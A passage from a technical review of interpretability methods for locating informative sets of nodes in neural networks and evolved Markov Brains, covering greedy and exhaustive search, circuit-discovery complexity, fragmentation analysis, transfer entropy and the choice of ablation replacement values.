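Backward removal is better suited to a different problem, finding the smallest set that does as well as the whole layer. Peña and Nilsson prove that it solves this problem if every combination of feature values has nonzero probability and no two classes ever tie for most likely. The solution is then unique and can be found without a search. It consists of exactly those features whose removal from the full set raises the error rate of the best possible classifier.

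Similarly, if every combination can occur, the smallest set that keeps all the unconditional information consists of the nodes whose essentiality in the full layer is above zero. Finding this set takes one evaluation for each node and one for the full layer.

A trained layer is unlikely to meet the first condition. Two exact copies never differ, and the three exact detectors produce only three of their eight possible patterns. All three detectors have zero essentiality, yet determining the label requires two of them. In the MNIST network, the hidden layer's low entropy suggests that most of the million possible patterns never occur.

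A weaker result is still possible without this condition. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) studies circuits, which are parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour when the rest is ablated. It distinguishes several meanings of "minimal". A circuit is locally minimal if removing any one component breaks it, and subset-minimal if removing any group of components breaks it. It is cardinally minimal if no working circuit has fewer components.

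Their toy example shows the difference. The network's output is the XOR of six nodes, some of which cancel out. Three of the six form a working circuit, and removing any one of them breaks it. But two of the three are identical, so removing both leaves a single node that works by itself.

This can't happen if adding components never breaks a working circuit, a property that Hadad and colleagues call monotonicity. They prove that greedy removal then ends with a subset-minimal circuit. A threshold on unconditional information, such as keeping at least 3 bits, has this property. So removing nodes until every further removal would go below the threshold leaves a set with no smaller subset that meets it. A single pass through the nodes in any order is enough, because a node that is needed in a set is also needed in any subset that meets the threshold. That takes 20 evaluations for 20 nodes. Removing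 the node whose removal loses the least information each time takes up to 210 but seems likely to end with fewer nodes.

The set may still not be the smallest. To find the smallest, Hadad and colleagues look for blocking sets, which are groups of nodes whose joint removal from the full network breaks it. Every working circuit must contain at least one node from each blocking set, and the smallest set that does so is the smallest circuit. In the four-node example with independent bits A and B, only Y2 holds B, so Y2 is a blocking set by itself. Y1 and Y3 both hold A, so together they form another. The smallest circuit therefore consists of Y2 and either Y1 or Y3.

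In a large network, one can list only the small blocking sets. These still give a lower limit on the size of the smallest circuit, and a greedy circuit that reaches this limit must be optimal. Hadad and colleagues used blocking sets of up to three components in image classifiers, including one for MNIST, and in some runs the greedy circuit reached the limit. For a layer of 20 nodes, checking all groups of up to three nodes would take 1,350 evaluations.

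### Why there is no general shortcut

Finding the fewest nodes that determine the label is hard even with the complete table. For every pair of images with different labels, the chosen nodes must include at least one on which the two images differ. This is the hitting set problem, which also arises with blocking sets. It is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Good solvers can still handle many practical cases.

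Finding circuits is at least as difficult. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analysed the search for a limited number of nodes that reproduce a feed-forward network's output when all the others are disabled. This problem is NP-complete for a single input and probably harder if the circuit has to work for every possible input. Keeping the network shallow doesn't make the problem easier. Finding a circuit close to the smallest size is also intractable under every kind of approximation they considered, including algorithms that are only probably correct.

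Programs that remove one component at a time still find interesting circuits. Adolfi and colleagues suggest this is because the programs solve an easier problem. They find quasi-minimal circuits, which work and contain at least one component known to be essential, but may contain many unnecessary ones.

These results concern the worst case, and a trained network could have a structure that makes the search easy. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it. The MNIST comparison is some evidence for it when the search is for information in small layers, though it covers only one dataset and two networks with 20 hidden nodes each. Hintze and Adami expect more failures in networks with more redundancy.

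### Choosing a search

Exhaustive search is practical for up to about 20 nodes, and there is little reason not to use it at that size. Fifteen nodes would take about 45 minutes at the reported speed. Exhaustive search also shows whether the best set of each size contains the best smaller sets, and so whether a single ranking of the nodes makes sense.

For somewhat larger layers, branch and bound can give the same answer as exhaustive search with less computation. Suppose the program has already found a three-node set that carries 2 bits. It can then discard any larger set that carries less than 2 bits, along with all its subsets, because removing nodes can't increase unconditional information. The time saved depends on the network. With relay information, discarding sets this way is safe only if the classifier is perfect.

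Beyond that, a beam search is a sensible default. It keeps the best w sets at each size, rather than just one, and tries every removal from each. A beam of two would be enough for the noisy detectors and for the encrypted pair with the third node, because the set that leads to the best single node ranks second. A beam search takes at most w times as long as the greedy search, so a beam of 100 would take up to 50 minutes for the MNIST network. One can double w until the results stop changing, although this doesn't prove that they are optimal.

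Branching at ties is better if the layer contains exact or near-exact copies, since it shows all the equivalent sets and not just one.

The plain greedy search is reasonable when there are too many networks for anything slower, as in the dropout experiments of Sardar and colleagues, or when a rough ranking is enough. It is still worth testing on a few of the networks by scoring all sets of up to three nodes. Scoring them all is feasible in a layer of 100 nodes, which has 166,750 such sets, and early mistakes are most likely to show in these small sets. If the greedy sets fall short of the best ones by more than the estimation error, a beam search is the better choice.

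## Finding informative node sets in Markov Brains

Markov Brains, which are evolved networks of binary nodes and logic gates, can be small enough to search exhaustively. Bohm and colleagues evolved Markov Brains with only eight memory nodes, which are hidden nodes that pass their states to the next update. They developed a method called information fragmentation analysis to score all 255 non-empty sets of these nodes.

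### Searching from small sets to large

The analysis begins with a feature X, which can be anything an observer would like to predict, such as the correct value of an output or the size of a falling block. It also needs a threshold θ, between 0 and 1, for the share of the feature's entropy that a set of nodes has to account for. A set Y_S is sufficient if

I(X;Y_S) ≥ θ H(X).

With θ = 1, a set of nodes is sufficient only if it predicts the feature perfectly. The distinct informative sets are the sufficient sets that contain no smaller sufficient set, and the size of the smallest is the feature's fragmentation. A fragmentation of 3, for example, means that no single node or pair is sufficient, but some set of three is. If even the full set of nodes is not sufficient, Bohm and colleagues record a fragmentation of −1.

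To find the fragmentation, the search scores single nodes, then pairs, then sets of three, and so on, stopping at the first sufficient set, which must be one of the smallest. With eight nodes, this takes at most 8 evaluations for a fragmentation of 1, 36 for 2 and 92 for 3. One extra evaluation, of all eight nodes together, shows whether any set is sufficient, because adding nodes never reduces unconditional information. Bohm and colleagues write that the search has to go through every set when none is sufficient, but this check makes that unnecessary.

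Greedy removal starts from the full set instead. With θH(X) as its threshold on unconditional information, it also ends with a distinct informative set, though perhaps not the smallest. A complete greedy search of N nodes takes N(N + 1)/2 evaluations, which equals the number of single nodes and pairs. So for a fragmentation of 1 or 2, searching upwards from small sets takes no more evaluations than a complete greedy search and is certain to find a smallest set. The upward search soon needs many more evaluations when information is more spread out. With 20 nodes and a fragmentation of 10, it could take 616,665 evaluations, while the greedy search takes 210.

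Bohm and colleagues also score every set against every feature without stopping early. They arrange the results in a fragmentation matrix, with one row per feature and one column per set. Each cell contains I(X;Y_S)/H(X), the share of the feature's entropy that the set accounts for. A row therefore shows all the distinct informative sets for a feature, while an unbranched greedy search finds only one.

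### A Brain that encrypts a bit to delay it

Bohm and colleagues first applied the analysis to a memory task called n-Back. A Brain receives one random bit at each update, and its five outputs, o1 to o5, must match the bits that arrived 1, 3, 5, 7 and 8 updates earlier. In 250 evolutionary runs of 40,000 generations each, 100 Brains reached perfect performance.

These Brains solve the same task in different ways. In the simplest one that Bohm and colleagues describe, bits pass from node to node unchanged, and every output has a fragmentation of 1. In the most fragmented one, output o3 needs nodes m1, m3 and m8.

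In a third Brain, nodes m2 and m7 together determine o5, but neither gives any information about it alone. The pair forms part of a delay that also uses node m6. Suppose that m6 holds the bits a, b, c, d and e at five successive updates. Writing ⊕ for XOR, the states are:

| Update | m6 | m2 | m7 | o5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | – | – | – |
| 2 | b | a | – | – |
| 3 | c | b | a ⊕ b | – |
| 4 | d | c | b ⊕ c | a |
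| 5 | e | d | c ⊕ d | b |

At each update, m2 copies the previous state of m6, and m7 takes the XOR of the previous states of m2 and m6. The output o5 takes the XOR of the previous states of m2 and m7. At update 4 this is b ⊕ (a ⊕ b), which is a. The output therefore shows each bit three updates after m6 held it. (The paper's text puts o5 two steps behind o3, but their required delays of 8 and 5 differ by three.)

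The key in this encryption is a bit the Brain needs anyway. When o5 has to output a, which arrived eight updates earlier, o4 has to output b, which arrived seven updates earlier. Node m2 holds b just before that, so it determines o4 by itself and is also one of the two nodes that together determine o5.

The encryption saves no time or nodes, because the bit would arrive at the same update through the same nodes if m7 copied m2 and o5 copied m7. Both versions give o5 the right answer, so they score the same on the task. Bohm and colleagues say that using encryption to produce a delay is not rare in their results.

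Encryption can also occur in a Brain whose outputs all have a fragmentation of 1, if the Brain decrypts the bits before they reach the nodes that feed the outputs. To detect this, Bohm and colleagues trace the information one update at a time. The features are now the states of the output and memory nodes after an update, and the candidate predictors are the input and memory nodes before it. For n-Back, this gives 13 features and 9 predictors, which form 511 sets. (The paper prints the numbers of features and predictors the wrong way round.)

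The result is an information flow graph, in which an arrow runs from each member of a distinct informative set to the feature that the set predicts perfectly. The number on each arrow is the share of the feature's entropy that the node accounts for by itself. The arrows from m2 and m7 to o5 are both labeled 0, so a graph built from single-node scores would leave them out.

### What greedy removal would do with the pair

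For the n-Back task, we can work out the result of a greedy search without the recordings. Output o5 will eventually depend on each of the last eight bits, so the memory must hold all eight in only eight binary nodes. In a perfect Brain, each of the 256 memory patterns must therefore stand for a different sequence of eight bits, and all the patterns are equally likely. There is no redundancy, and each output has only one distinct informative set.

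Suppose we want the nodes that determine o5, and the search tracks unconditional information. All eight nodes together hold 1 bit about o5. Removing any node other than m2 or m7 loses nothing, so the search removes the other six first, in an arbitrary order. Removing either m2 or m7 then loses the whole bit, and removing the last node loses nothing further. The aggregated information is 1 bit each for m2 and m7 and 0 for the rest, which is correct. Measuring each node's essentiality in the full set gives the same answer in nine evaluations.

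If the search tracks relay information, the score is 1 bit minus the information the remainder contains about o5. No single node contains any of this information, so all eight nodes tie in the first round. If the search breaks ties by removing the lowest-numbered node, it removes m1 to m6, including m2, without loss. Removing m7 next would put both m2 and m7 in the remainder and lose the bit, so the search removes m8 and keeps m7 until the end. Node m7 then scores 1 bit, while m2 scores 0, the same as the six nodes unrelated to o5. If the search broke ties at random, its last two nodes would be m2 and m7 in only 1 of 28 searches on average.

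The node m7 is indispensable, as its relay information indicates, because the other seven nodes can't supply the bit without it. The same is true of m2, but the ranking doesn't show this.

Hintze and Adami didn't test their greedy search on Markov Brains. The studies of Markov Brains described here scored either all sets of nodes, single nodes, or pairs, so they don't show how well greedy removal works on recorded Brains. There is little reason to use it on Brains with eight memory nodes. It would become useful for Brains with several dozen nodes if most of their features needed more than two or three nodes.

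### When the information leaves the memory

The second task, Block Catch, requires a Brain to combine information over time. A paddle moves left and right at the bottom of a world 20 units wide and 32 units high, while one block at a time falls diagonally towards it. The Brain has to catch all blocks of size 2 and right-moving blocks of size 3, and avoid all blocks of size 4 and left-moving blocks of size 3. The paddle has four upward-facing sensors with a gap in the middle, so the Brain often can't identify a block from a single reading.

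Here the features are facts about the world, such as the block's size, its direction and whether the Brain should catch it. Bohm and colleagues made one fragmentation matrix from the whole of each fall and another from the last quarter, when the Brain's behaviour suggested that it had mostly decided what to do. In the three perfect Brains they present, the memory predicts some features better late in the fall but still doesn't predict many of them perfectly, although one would expect it to identify the block by then.

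Bohm and colleagues suggest two explanations. A Brain may discard the facts once it has selected a movement, or it may store information outside itself by moving the paddle to a position where later sensor readings reflect what it has already determined.

The simplest of the three Brains seems to do some of both. Late in the fall, a block of size 2 is above the gap between the sensors, a right-moving block of size 3 covers one sensor, and blocks to be avoided cover none. The sensors no longer affect the motors. One memory node, m3, sets the motors, and it reliably holds only the direction in which to move. The memory no longer holds the block's size, although the paddle's position still partly depends on that size.

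In Block Catch, unlike in the MNIST classifier, information can leave the memory as a movement and return through the sensors, which is a difficulty for any method that looks for information only in hidden nodes. Hintze and colleagues, who evolved networks on an easier version of this task, note that the information shared by world, memory and sensors is mostly negative. Memory and sensors therefore hold part of the information in encrypted form. The Block Catch matrices contain only memory nodes, so they would miss this part. Adding the four sensors as candidates would give 4,095 sets, which is still easy to search.

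The flow graphs also change during the fall. In an analysis of the whole fall, signals in the most complex of the three Brains take up to five updates to travel from sensors to motors. In the last quarter, they pass through at most one node, and a loop between m2 and m4 becomes a one-way connection. The gates don't change, but the Brain uses fewer of them then. A greedy search on recordings of the whole fall would mix these two phases, so it makes sense to search each phase separately.

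### Sets that predict without causing

In the same Brain, late in the fall, two sets of nodes each predict the next state of m4 perfectly. One consists of m4 itself and the sensors i2 and i4, and the other has m7 in place of i4. Nodes i2 and m4 are in both sets, so they must be necessary for the prediction, but the recordings can't show whether the Brain relies on i4 or m7.

This may be coincidental prediction, with one node only mirroring the other. Bohm and colleagues try to resolve such cases by checking the wiring, and they discard a set if no gate connects it to the feature. Here, the wiring allows both explanations, so they draw the arrows from i4 and m7 in red to mark them as uncertain.

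Greedy removal on unconditional information would hide this uncertainty, as it does with exact copies. Changing only i4 or only m7 in the running Brain would be a more direct test.

### Complex information flow and mutation

Bohm and colleagues use the number of arrows in a flow graph as a measure of complexity. Since this number can vary widely among perfect Brains, they tested whether mutations harm more complex Brains more. They made 100 mutated copies of each perfect Block Catch Brain and compared the copies' average score with the original's. Copies of Brains with more arrows lost more performance.

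This could be because complex Markov Brains have more gates, and so more genes that a mutation can damage. Bohm and colleagues repeated the test on evolved recurrent neural networks, whose genomes encode a fixed number of weights, and found the same relationship, so the number of genes can't be the whole explanation. However, a larger share of the weights may matter in a network with more arrows, in which case mutations would do more damage even though the number of weights is the same. The result supports a link between complex flow and fragility, but it doesn't show that encryption itself makes a network fragile.

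Bohm and colleagues speculate that encrypted information might help a population adapt when its environment changes. They haven't tested this.

### What scores for single nodes miss

Earlier work on evolved networks looked for information one node at a time. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, defined representation as the information that a network's internal states hold about the world beyond what its sensors currently show:

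R = I(E;M|S),

where E is the state of the world, M the internal states and S the sensor states. A camera has no representation in this sense, because its stored picture contains only what came in through its sensor. Relay information conditions on the remainder for a similar reason.

Marstaller and colleagues evolved 200 populations of Markov Brains and 200 of neural networks to catch small blocks and avoid large ones. Eighteen of the Markov Brains evolved to do this perfectly, but none of the neural networks did. Representation (R) correlated with performance among the Brains (0.55) but not among the neural networks. They could reduce one perfect Brain to eight logical rules, yet still considered its strategy hard to understand. They also measured R for each node and each fact about the block, and found that some nodes mainly represented one fact, while others represented several.

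They also pointed out that two nodes can together represent more than the sum of what each represents alone, and that finding the best combination would require searching every way of dividing the network. Fragmentation analysis does this kind of search.

Both types of network represented the world as it was two updates earlier better than as it was one update earlier or at the current update. Signals take time to pass through the gates, so comparing node states only with the current world would underestimate how much information the nodes hold. When applying greedy removal to a Markov Brain, it therefore makes sense to try several delays between the label and the recorded states.

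In 2018, Hintze and colleagues used the same measure to compare Markov Brains with two kinds of recurrent neural network, and found the least smearing in the Brains. Of 400 populations of each type, 154 produced a perfect Markov Brain, 130 a perfect simple recurrent network and 64 a perfect long short-term memory network (a recurrent network with a more elaborate memory). A few nodes in the Markov Brains took on information about the block's direction early in evolution, while nearly all the nodes in the simple recurrent networks held some of it.

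Hintze and colleagues think the wiring may explain the difference, because a gate connects only a few nodes, while in the recurrent networks nearly every node connects to every other node. They didn't test trained networks, and they say this comparison has yet to be done.

Information in the Markov Brains may also be less concentrated in a few nodes than it appears. Hintze and colleagues measured information in single nodes, which would score both m2 and m7 at zero for the bit that o5 needs. A map of single-node scores can therefore look sparse either because a few nodes hold the information or because many nodes hold it in encrypted form. Encryption was common in the n-Back Brains, so the 2018 comparison would be worth repeating with sets of nodes.

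### Where transfer entropy misleads

Transfer entropy is a common way to infer information flow from recordings, especially in neuroscience. If one looks back a single update, the transfer entropy from node Y to node Z is

TE(Y→Z) = I(Z_(t+1);Y_t|Z_t).

Transfer entropy from Y to Z measures how much the current state of Y helps to predict the next state of Z when the current state of Z is already known. For the XOR delay, the transfer entropy to o5 is zero from both m2 and m7, although the two nodes together determine o5 completely. Feedback causes a different error. If the next state of Z is the XOR of the current states of Y and Z, transfer entropy attributes the whole bit to Y, even though the current state of Z matters just as much.

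Tehrani-Saleh and Adami tested how much these errors matter in Brains evolved either to detect the direction of motion from two sensors or to locate a sound from its arrival times at two ears. Of 100 populations for each task, 98 produced a perfect motion detector and 71 a perfect sound locator. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami worked out the real connections between nodes from the gates and their logic, then counted every transfer entropy above zero as a reported connection.

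| Task | Real connections found | Absent connections reported | Correct reports per Brain | False reports per Brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion detection | 73.1% | 7.7% | 6.8 | 19.0 |
| Sound localisation | 78.7% | 18.5% | 10.1 | 45.1 |

The second column makes the method look better than it is. Most pairs of nodes have no connection, so even a low rate of false reports produces many false connections. Only about a quarter of the reported connections in motion detection are real, and fewer than a fifth in sound localisation. Requiring a higher transfer entropy removes some false reports but also misses more real connections.

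Tehrani-Saleh and Adami attribute the missed connections to gates that encrypt or obfuscate their inputs. Fragmentation analysis solves this problem by scoring sets of nodes.

The false reports have another cause. The recordings contained only 64 snapshots of each motion detector and 20 of each sound locator, so some nodes matched by accident. Repeating the trials wouldn't help, because these Brains are deterministic and would produce the same snapshots. Accidental matches are even more likely for sets of nodes than for pairs. With 20 snapshots, a handful of binary nodes may have a different pattern in nearly every snapshot and so seem to predict any feature. Such matches are much less likely for small sets in the Block Catch recordings, which have 3,720 snapshots. But more data doesn't always separate a cause from its copy, as the uncertain arrows from i4 and m7 show.

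## Testing the located nodes by knockout and noise

A search on recorded activations can't always distinguish the nodes a network uses from nodes that only mirror them, as with i4 and m7 in the Block Catch Brain. The nodes it finds therefore need to be tested in the running network.

Hintze and Adami expect that disturbing nodes whose information the network uses will spoil its answers, and that disturbing other nodes will leave the answers unchanged. Both expectations can fail, partly because the replacement value itself affects the network.

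### What to put in a node's place

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) divides these effects into deletion and spoofing. Deletion, the only effect a test of importance should measure, is the loss of the information that the node's activation carried about the current input. Spoofing happens when the replacement value adds false information. The network may then treat the input as a different one or have to process a combination of activations that never occurred in training.

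The node that is always 1.0 carries no information to delete, so any damage from ablating it is spoofing. Even setting it to 0 may change the answers, because it adds the same amount to an output node's sum for every image and training has adjusted the other weights to that amount.

Hintze and Adami still set a knocked-out node to zero, because they consider this closest to removing it and shrinking the weight matrices. They objected to using random numbers because one has to choose a distribution and range, and because the numbers still reach the output nodes, so the node isn't really disabled.

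The choice of replacement can matter a lot when a node does hold information. For example, a 7-detector might have an activation of 0.9 for 7s and −0.9 for all other numerals, with every numeral equally common. The output is "7" whenever the activation is above −0.5. The table shows how often the answer to "is it a 7?" is wrong after ablation, and how the same replacement affects the node that is always 1.0.

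| Replacement | 7-detector: wrong answers | Node that is always 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 90% | Output sums shift |
| Constant of −1 | 10% | Output sums shift twice as far |
| The node's mean | 10% | No change |
| Random number between −1 and 1 | 70% | Output sums fluctuate |
| Activation from a random other image | 18% | No change |
| Optimised constant | 10% | No change |

None of these replacements depends on the current image, so they all delete the same information. Li and Janson call this total ablation. Without any information about the image, the network does best by always answering "no", which is wrong only for the 7s, or 10% of images. Any error above 10% in the table is spoofing. Setting the node to zero does badly because zero is above the threshold, so the network classifies every image as a 7. Someone looking at these errors might conclude that the node is needed to recognise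 1s and 4s.

Li and Janson's optimal ablation replaces a node's value with the constant that does the least damage to the network's performance. They prove that no other total ablation does less damage. The average damage from a random replacement is an average of the damage from each of its possible values held constant, so it can't be lower than the damage from the best constant. In practice, they start from the node's mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent.

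The mean is a good choice for both nodes in the table, but it can be a value that never occurs. If a node is at 0.9 for half of the images and −0.9 for the rest, its mean is 0, and training did not determine how the output should respond to 0. In a Markov Brain, the mean can't be used because the gates read only 0 or 1.

An activation taken from another image is always realistic for a single node. With several nodes, the combination may match no real image if each activation comes from a different image.

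An optimised constant can make a node that serves a rare class look unimportant. The 7-detector holds all of the network's information about 7s, yet removing it makes only 10% of answers wrong. The constant also has to be found again for every set of nodes, which makes the method slow to use in a search.

Some replacements delete only part of the information. Adding a little random noise to the 7-detector's activation would rarely push it across the threshold, so the node would seem unimportant. For language models, researchers often use counterfactual ablation, which replaces a node's activation with the one from a similar text where only the relevant words are changed. This limits spoofing, but Li and Janson note that the replacement still depends on the original text and can contain useful information about it. Researchers also have to design the matching texts for each task.

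Measuring information instead of accuracy removes some of these differences. In all six rows of the table, the output after ablating the 7-detector shares 0 bits with the answer to "is it a 7?". Accuracy for a single numeral can be especially misleading, because a network that answers "7" to everything after a knockout still recognises 100% of the 7s.

### How far the choice changes the results

Li and Janson compared replacements in GPT-2-small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The task was to complete sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go to a shop and Mary gives something to John. They ablated the model's larger components (attention heads, which move information between words, and blocks of ordinary nodes) one at a time and measured how much the predictions changed.

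For the median component, replacing its activations with an optimised constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing them with zero, 17.7% as much as using activations from other texts, and 33.0% as much as using the mean. Most of the damage measured by the usual methods was therefore due to spoofing. The choice of replacement also changed how components ranked. The correlation with the ranking from counterfactual ablation was 0.59 for zero, about 0.83 for both the mean and activations from other texts, and 0.91 for the optimised constant.

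Agreement with counterfactual ablation doesn't prove accuracy, since nobody knows the true importance of these components. The composite MNIST network would be a useful second test, because its wiring determines which output each hidden node feeds.

The replacement value can also change how good a whole set of components looks. Other researchers had worked out by hand which connections in GPT-2-small do the Mary-and-John task. This circuit looked poor with the usual replacements, because an automatic search found circuits with fewer connections and 84–85% less damage. With optimised constants, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less damage than the handmade one.

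Li and Janson also got different locations when they looked for stored facts in GPT-2-XL, a larger version of the model. In this test, the model completes a sentence about, for example, the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. The experimenter disturbs the words "Eiffel Tower", then restores the original activations of one part of the model and measures how much of the lost probability of "Paris" returns.

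When the disturbance was random noise, no group of five neighbouring attention layers restored more than 20.2% at the last word, and layers in the middle of the model seemed to contribute about 7%. With an optimised constant, layers 30 to 34 restored 42.6%, and the middle layers only 1.7%. The second map is sharper and so easier to use, but its sharpness alone doesn't show that it is correct.

### Ordering nodes by ablation

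Ablation can produce the ranking of nodes as well as check it. Starting with the intact network, the search noises each hidden node one at a time, runs all the images and measures the information I(X;X_out) that label and output still share. The node whose noising leaves the most information stays noised, and the search repeats the test on the remaining nodes. When all the nodes are noised, no information is left. For 20 nodes this takes 210 runs over the images, plus repeats to average out the random values.

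This avoids most of the estimation problems of the search on recorded activations. It doesn't require rounding activations to 0 or 1 or counting hidden patterns. For ten numerals, the estimate needs only a 10 × 10 table of labels and answers, and with 60,000 images the leading term of the bias is at most about 0.001 bits.

A related program, ACDC, which Li and Janson include in their comparison, removes connections instead of nodes. It goes through the connections once and permanently ablates each one whose removal worsens the output by less than a set tolerance. This is faster than comparing all the candidates before each removal, but the circuit it finds can depend on the order in which it tries the connections.

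The two-node networks show what ablation finds when information is redundant or encrypted. Each network passes on one fair bit. The table gives the information, in bits, that the label and output still share after node 1 is ablated, next to the unconditional information of node 2.

| Network | Node 2: unconditional information | Node 1 fixed at 0 | Node 1 replaced by a random bit | Node 1 fixed at the best constant |
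|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies, output is their OR | 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 1 |
| Copies, output is their AND | 1 | 0 | 0.31 | 1 |
| Copies, output reads only node 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Key and encrypted bit, output is their XOR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the output is the OR of two copies of the label, replacing node 1 with a random bit has no effect if the label is 1, because node 2 already turns the output on. If the label is 0, the random bit wrongly turns the output on half the time, which leaves 0.31 bits. Greedy noising therefore records a loss of 0.69 bits for whichever copy it noises first and 0.31 bits for the other, although either copy alone would be enough.

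Noising either node of the encrypted pair loses the whole bit, and then noising the other loses nothing more. A search that tracks unconditional information shows the same pattern, so the running total again gives both nodes 1 bit.

If nodes 1 and 2 hold copies of the same bit but the output depends only on node 1, greedy noising first adds noise to node 2, which loses no information, and then to node 1, which loses the whole bit. Greedy noising therefore identifies which copy the network uses, which no calculation on the recorded activations can do.

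The first column of the table limits the others. By the data processing inequality, when the replacement values are unrelated to the image, the output can't share more information with the label than the untouched nodes do. The gap is information about the label that the untouched nodes contain but the output doesn't. For two copies behind an AND, fixing node 1 at 0 leaves a gap of one bit. The encrypted pair has no gap, so measuring both quantities distinguishes two networks that give the same result under knockout.

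One can also run the search in reverse, by noising every node and restoring them one at a time, as in the Eiffel Tower test. Restoring a single copy brings back some or all of the information if the output uses that copy, but restoring half of an encrypted pair brings back nothing. Like forward selection, this search is therefore good at finding copies and bad at finding encrypted information.

### The knockout test on the MNIST networks

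Hintze and Adami used ablation to check their relay sets rather than to find them. They knocked out sets of hidden nodes by setting them to zero and measured the damage for each numeral. Larger sets tend to relay more information and to do more damage when knocked out, which would inflate a simple correlation between the two. They therefore fitted a multiple linear regression that predicts the knockout effect from both the set's particular relay information and its size.

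They report that relay information explained at least 75% of the variance in the knockout effect in the composite network and at least 45% in the full network. They attribute the weaker result to information being spread over many nodes in the full network.

Set size can't account for the 75%. Each numeral in the composite has its own two nodes. If the damage depended only on whether those two were in the set, set size would explain at most 10% of the variance, because the other 18 nodes change the size without changing the damage. The actual limit is slightly higher because nodes that belong to other numerals have some influence on the answer. The 75% is therefore good evidence that the relay sets in the composite work as their information suggests.

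The 45% is harder to interpret, as a simple model of 20 nodes shows. Each node adds a fixed amount to the damage and a fixed amount to the information of every set that contains it. Ten nodes each do three times as much damage as each of the others, and ten each hold three times as much information as each of the others. Five nodes belong to both groups, as expected by chance, so a node's information is unrelated to the damage it does. Yet across all possible sets, information alone explains 64% of the variance in damage, and set size alone explains 80%.

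So a high percentage isn't enough without knowing how much relay information adds to a regression that already includes set size. The regression coefficients come closer to measuring this. In the simple model, the coefficient for information would be zero once size is included, but Hintze and Adami found that information had more influence than size.

But they don't state whether they put the two variables on a common scale. Information about one numeral ranges from 0 to 0.47 bits, and set size ranges from 1 to 20 nodes. If the two variables had the same effect over their full ranges, the coefficient per bit would be about 40 times the coefficient per node.

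Part of the relationship is also built in. If the program conditions on the remainder, relay information sets a minimum for the damage to a perfect classifier. The regression would then mainly test how well relay information predicts damage beyond that minimum.

Hintze and Adami support their comparison with an F-test, a standard test of significance, which gave a value above 150,000. The test assumes independent observations, but the sets overlap heavily, since each node belongs to half of all possible sets and two sets picked at random share about five nodes. Even if the regression covered all 1,048,575 sets, they came from only 20 nodes in one network. Treating them as a million independent observations would make almost any effect significant. For example, a regression that explained 0.01% of the variance would have an F value of about 52, far above the usual threshold for significance.

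A shuffling test would account for the overlap between node sets. It keeps the knockout results as they are, randomly shuffles the labels of the 20 nodes in the information results, and repeats the regression. This preserves the set sizes and overlaps but removes any connection between a node's information and its damage. If 1,000 shuffles hardly ever match the percentage from the real data, the connection is real in that network. Testing whether it holds for MNIST networks in general requires training many networks and treating each as one data point.

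The regression doesn't test the greedy search either, because it mostly uses sets the search would never choose. A more direct check is to knock out the greedy set for a numeral and compare the damage with that from knocking out random sets of the same size.

### When information and ablation disagree

Knocking out nodes one at a time can miss redundant information, such as two copies of a bit combined by OR, but knocking out both copies reveals it. To find such cases without trying every pair, one can look for nodes that have high unconditional information but a small knockout effect, and then knock out together those with similar recorded activations.

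Hintze and Adami also warn of the opposite error, in which noising a node that has no information or function disturbs the output. The node that is always 1.0 is one example, though replacing its value with its activation from another image avoids the problem.

Sometimes knocking out a single node disturbs the network's answers whatever constant replaces it. Suppose two hidden nodes both follow the thickness of the pen stroke, which is unrelated to the numeral, and an output node adds one and subtracts the other. Their contributions cancel, and a third node carries the information about the label. Neither stroke node helps any set of nodes predict the label, so a search that tracks unconditional information removes both without loss. But fixing only one leaves the other's contribution uncancelled, and stroke thickness then disturbs the answers.

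Ablating both nodes together does no harm if their replacement values also cancel, which they do if both come from the same other image. Adding a node to the noised set can therefore increase the information that survives. A greedy ablation search may miss this because ablating the first node of the pair appears to lose a lot of information. The noise experiments of Qian and colleagues suggest that such cancellation is plausible in trained networks.

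The ablation result for a stroke node is correct, because the output does depend on that node varying together with its partner. But it would be a mistake to conclude from this that the node carries information about the numeral.

Information scores and knockouts also disagreed in *Efficient neural decoding of self-location with a deep recurrent network* (2019). Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues trained a network to estimate a rat's position in a one-metre square from the firing of 63 neurons in its hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation. They then set the activity of one neuron at a time to zero. These neurons were the network's inputs, not hidden nodes, but the problem of choosing a replacement value is the same.

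The intact network had an average error of 12.5 cm. Removing the most influential neuron raised it to 14.7 cm, while removing the least influential one raised it to 12.6 cm. For more than half of the neurons, the increase was smaller than the normal variation between repeated trainings.

The most influential neuron had no clear preference for any location. It fired four times as much as any other, and Tampuu and colleagues think this is why the network was so sensitive to losing it. Setting it to zero probably took it far outside its normal range, so much of the damage may have come from spoofing. When they measured how much a small change in each neuron's activity would affect the error, the same neuron ranked 47th out of 63.

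Across all the neurons, the knockout effect correlated with firing rate (0.50) but not with a standard measure of how much information a neuron's firing gives about location (−0.09, p = 0.48). That measure scores neurons one at a time, so it misses encrypted information and ignores redundancy. The disagreement could therefore come from either the information measure or the knockout method. Replacing each neuron's activity with its mean or with its activity from another moment would help show which.

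### Knockout with retraining

Tampuu and colleagues distinguish knockout before training, when the network can learn to make up for the lost input, from knockout after training, when it has no chance to adapt. Their own experiment and the one by Hintze and Adami both use knockout after training.

For hidden nodes, it matters how much of the network one retrains. Retraining all of it mainly shows whether the task needs that many nodes. The MNIST task probably doesn't, whichever node one removes, since the networks that Sardar and colleagues trained gained little accuracy from extra nodes near that size. The remaining nodes also take on new roles during retraining, so the result no longer describes the original network. In the encrypted pair, for example, the surviving node could learn to hold the label.

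Retraining only the output weights leaves the hidden nodes unchanged. If a knockout breaks the network and new output weights repair it, the remaining nodes still held the information in a form that an output node can read, but the old weights weren't using it properly. This would happen with two copies behind an AND and with the stroke nodes.

A failed repair is harder to interpret, because the untouched nodes may still hold encrypted information that the output node can't use. An output node that only sums weighted activations and applies tanh can't compute the XOR needed to decode it. The unconditional information of the untouched nodes can show whether this has happened, if there are enough images to estimate it.

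## Applying the method to recurrent networks and larger models

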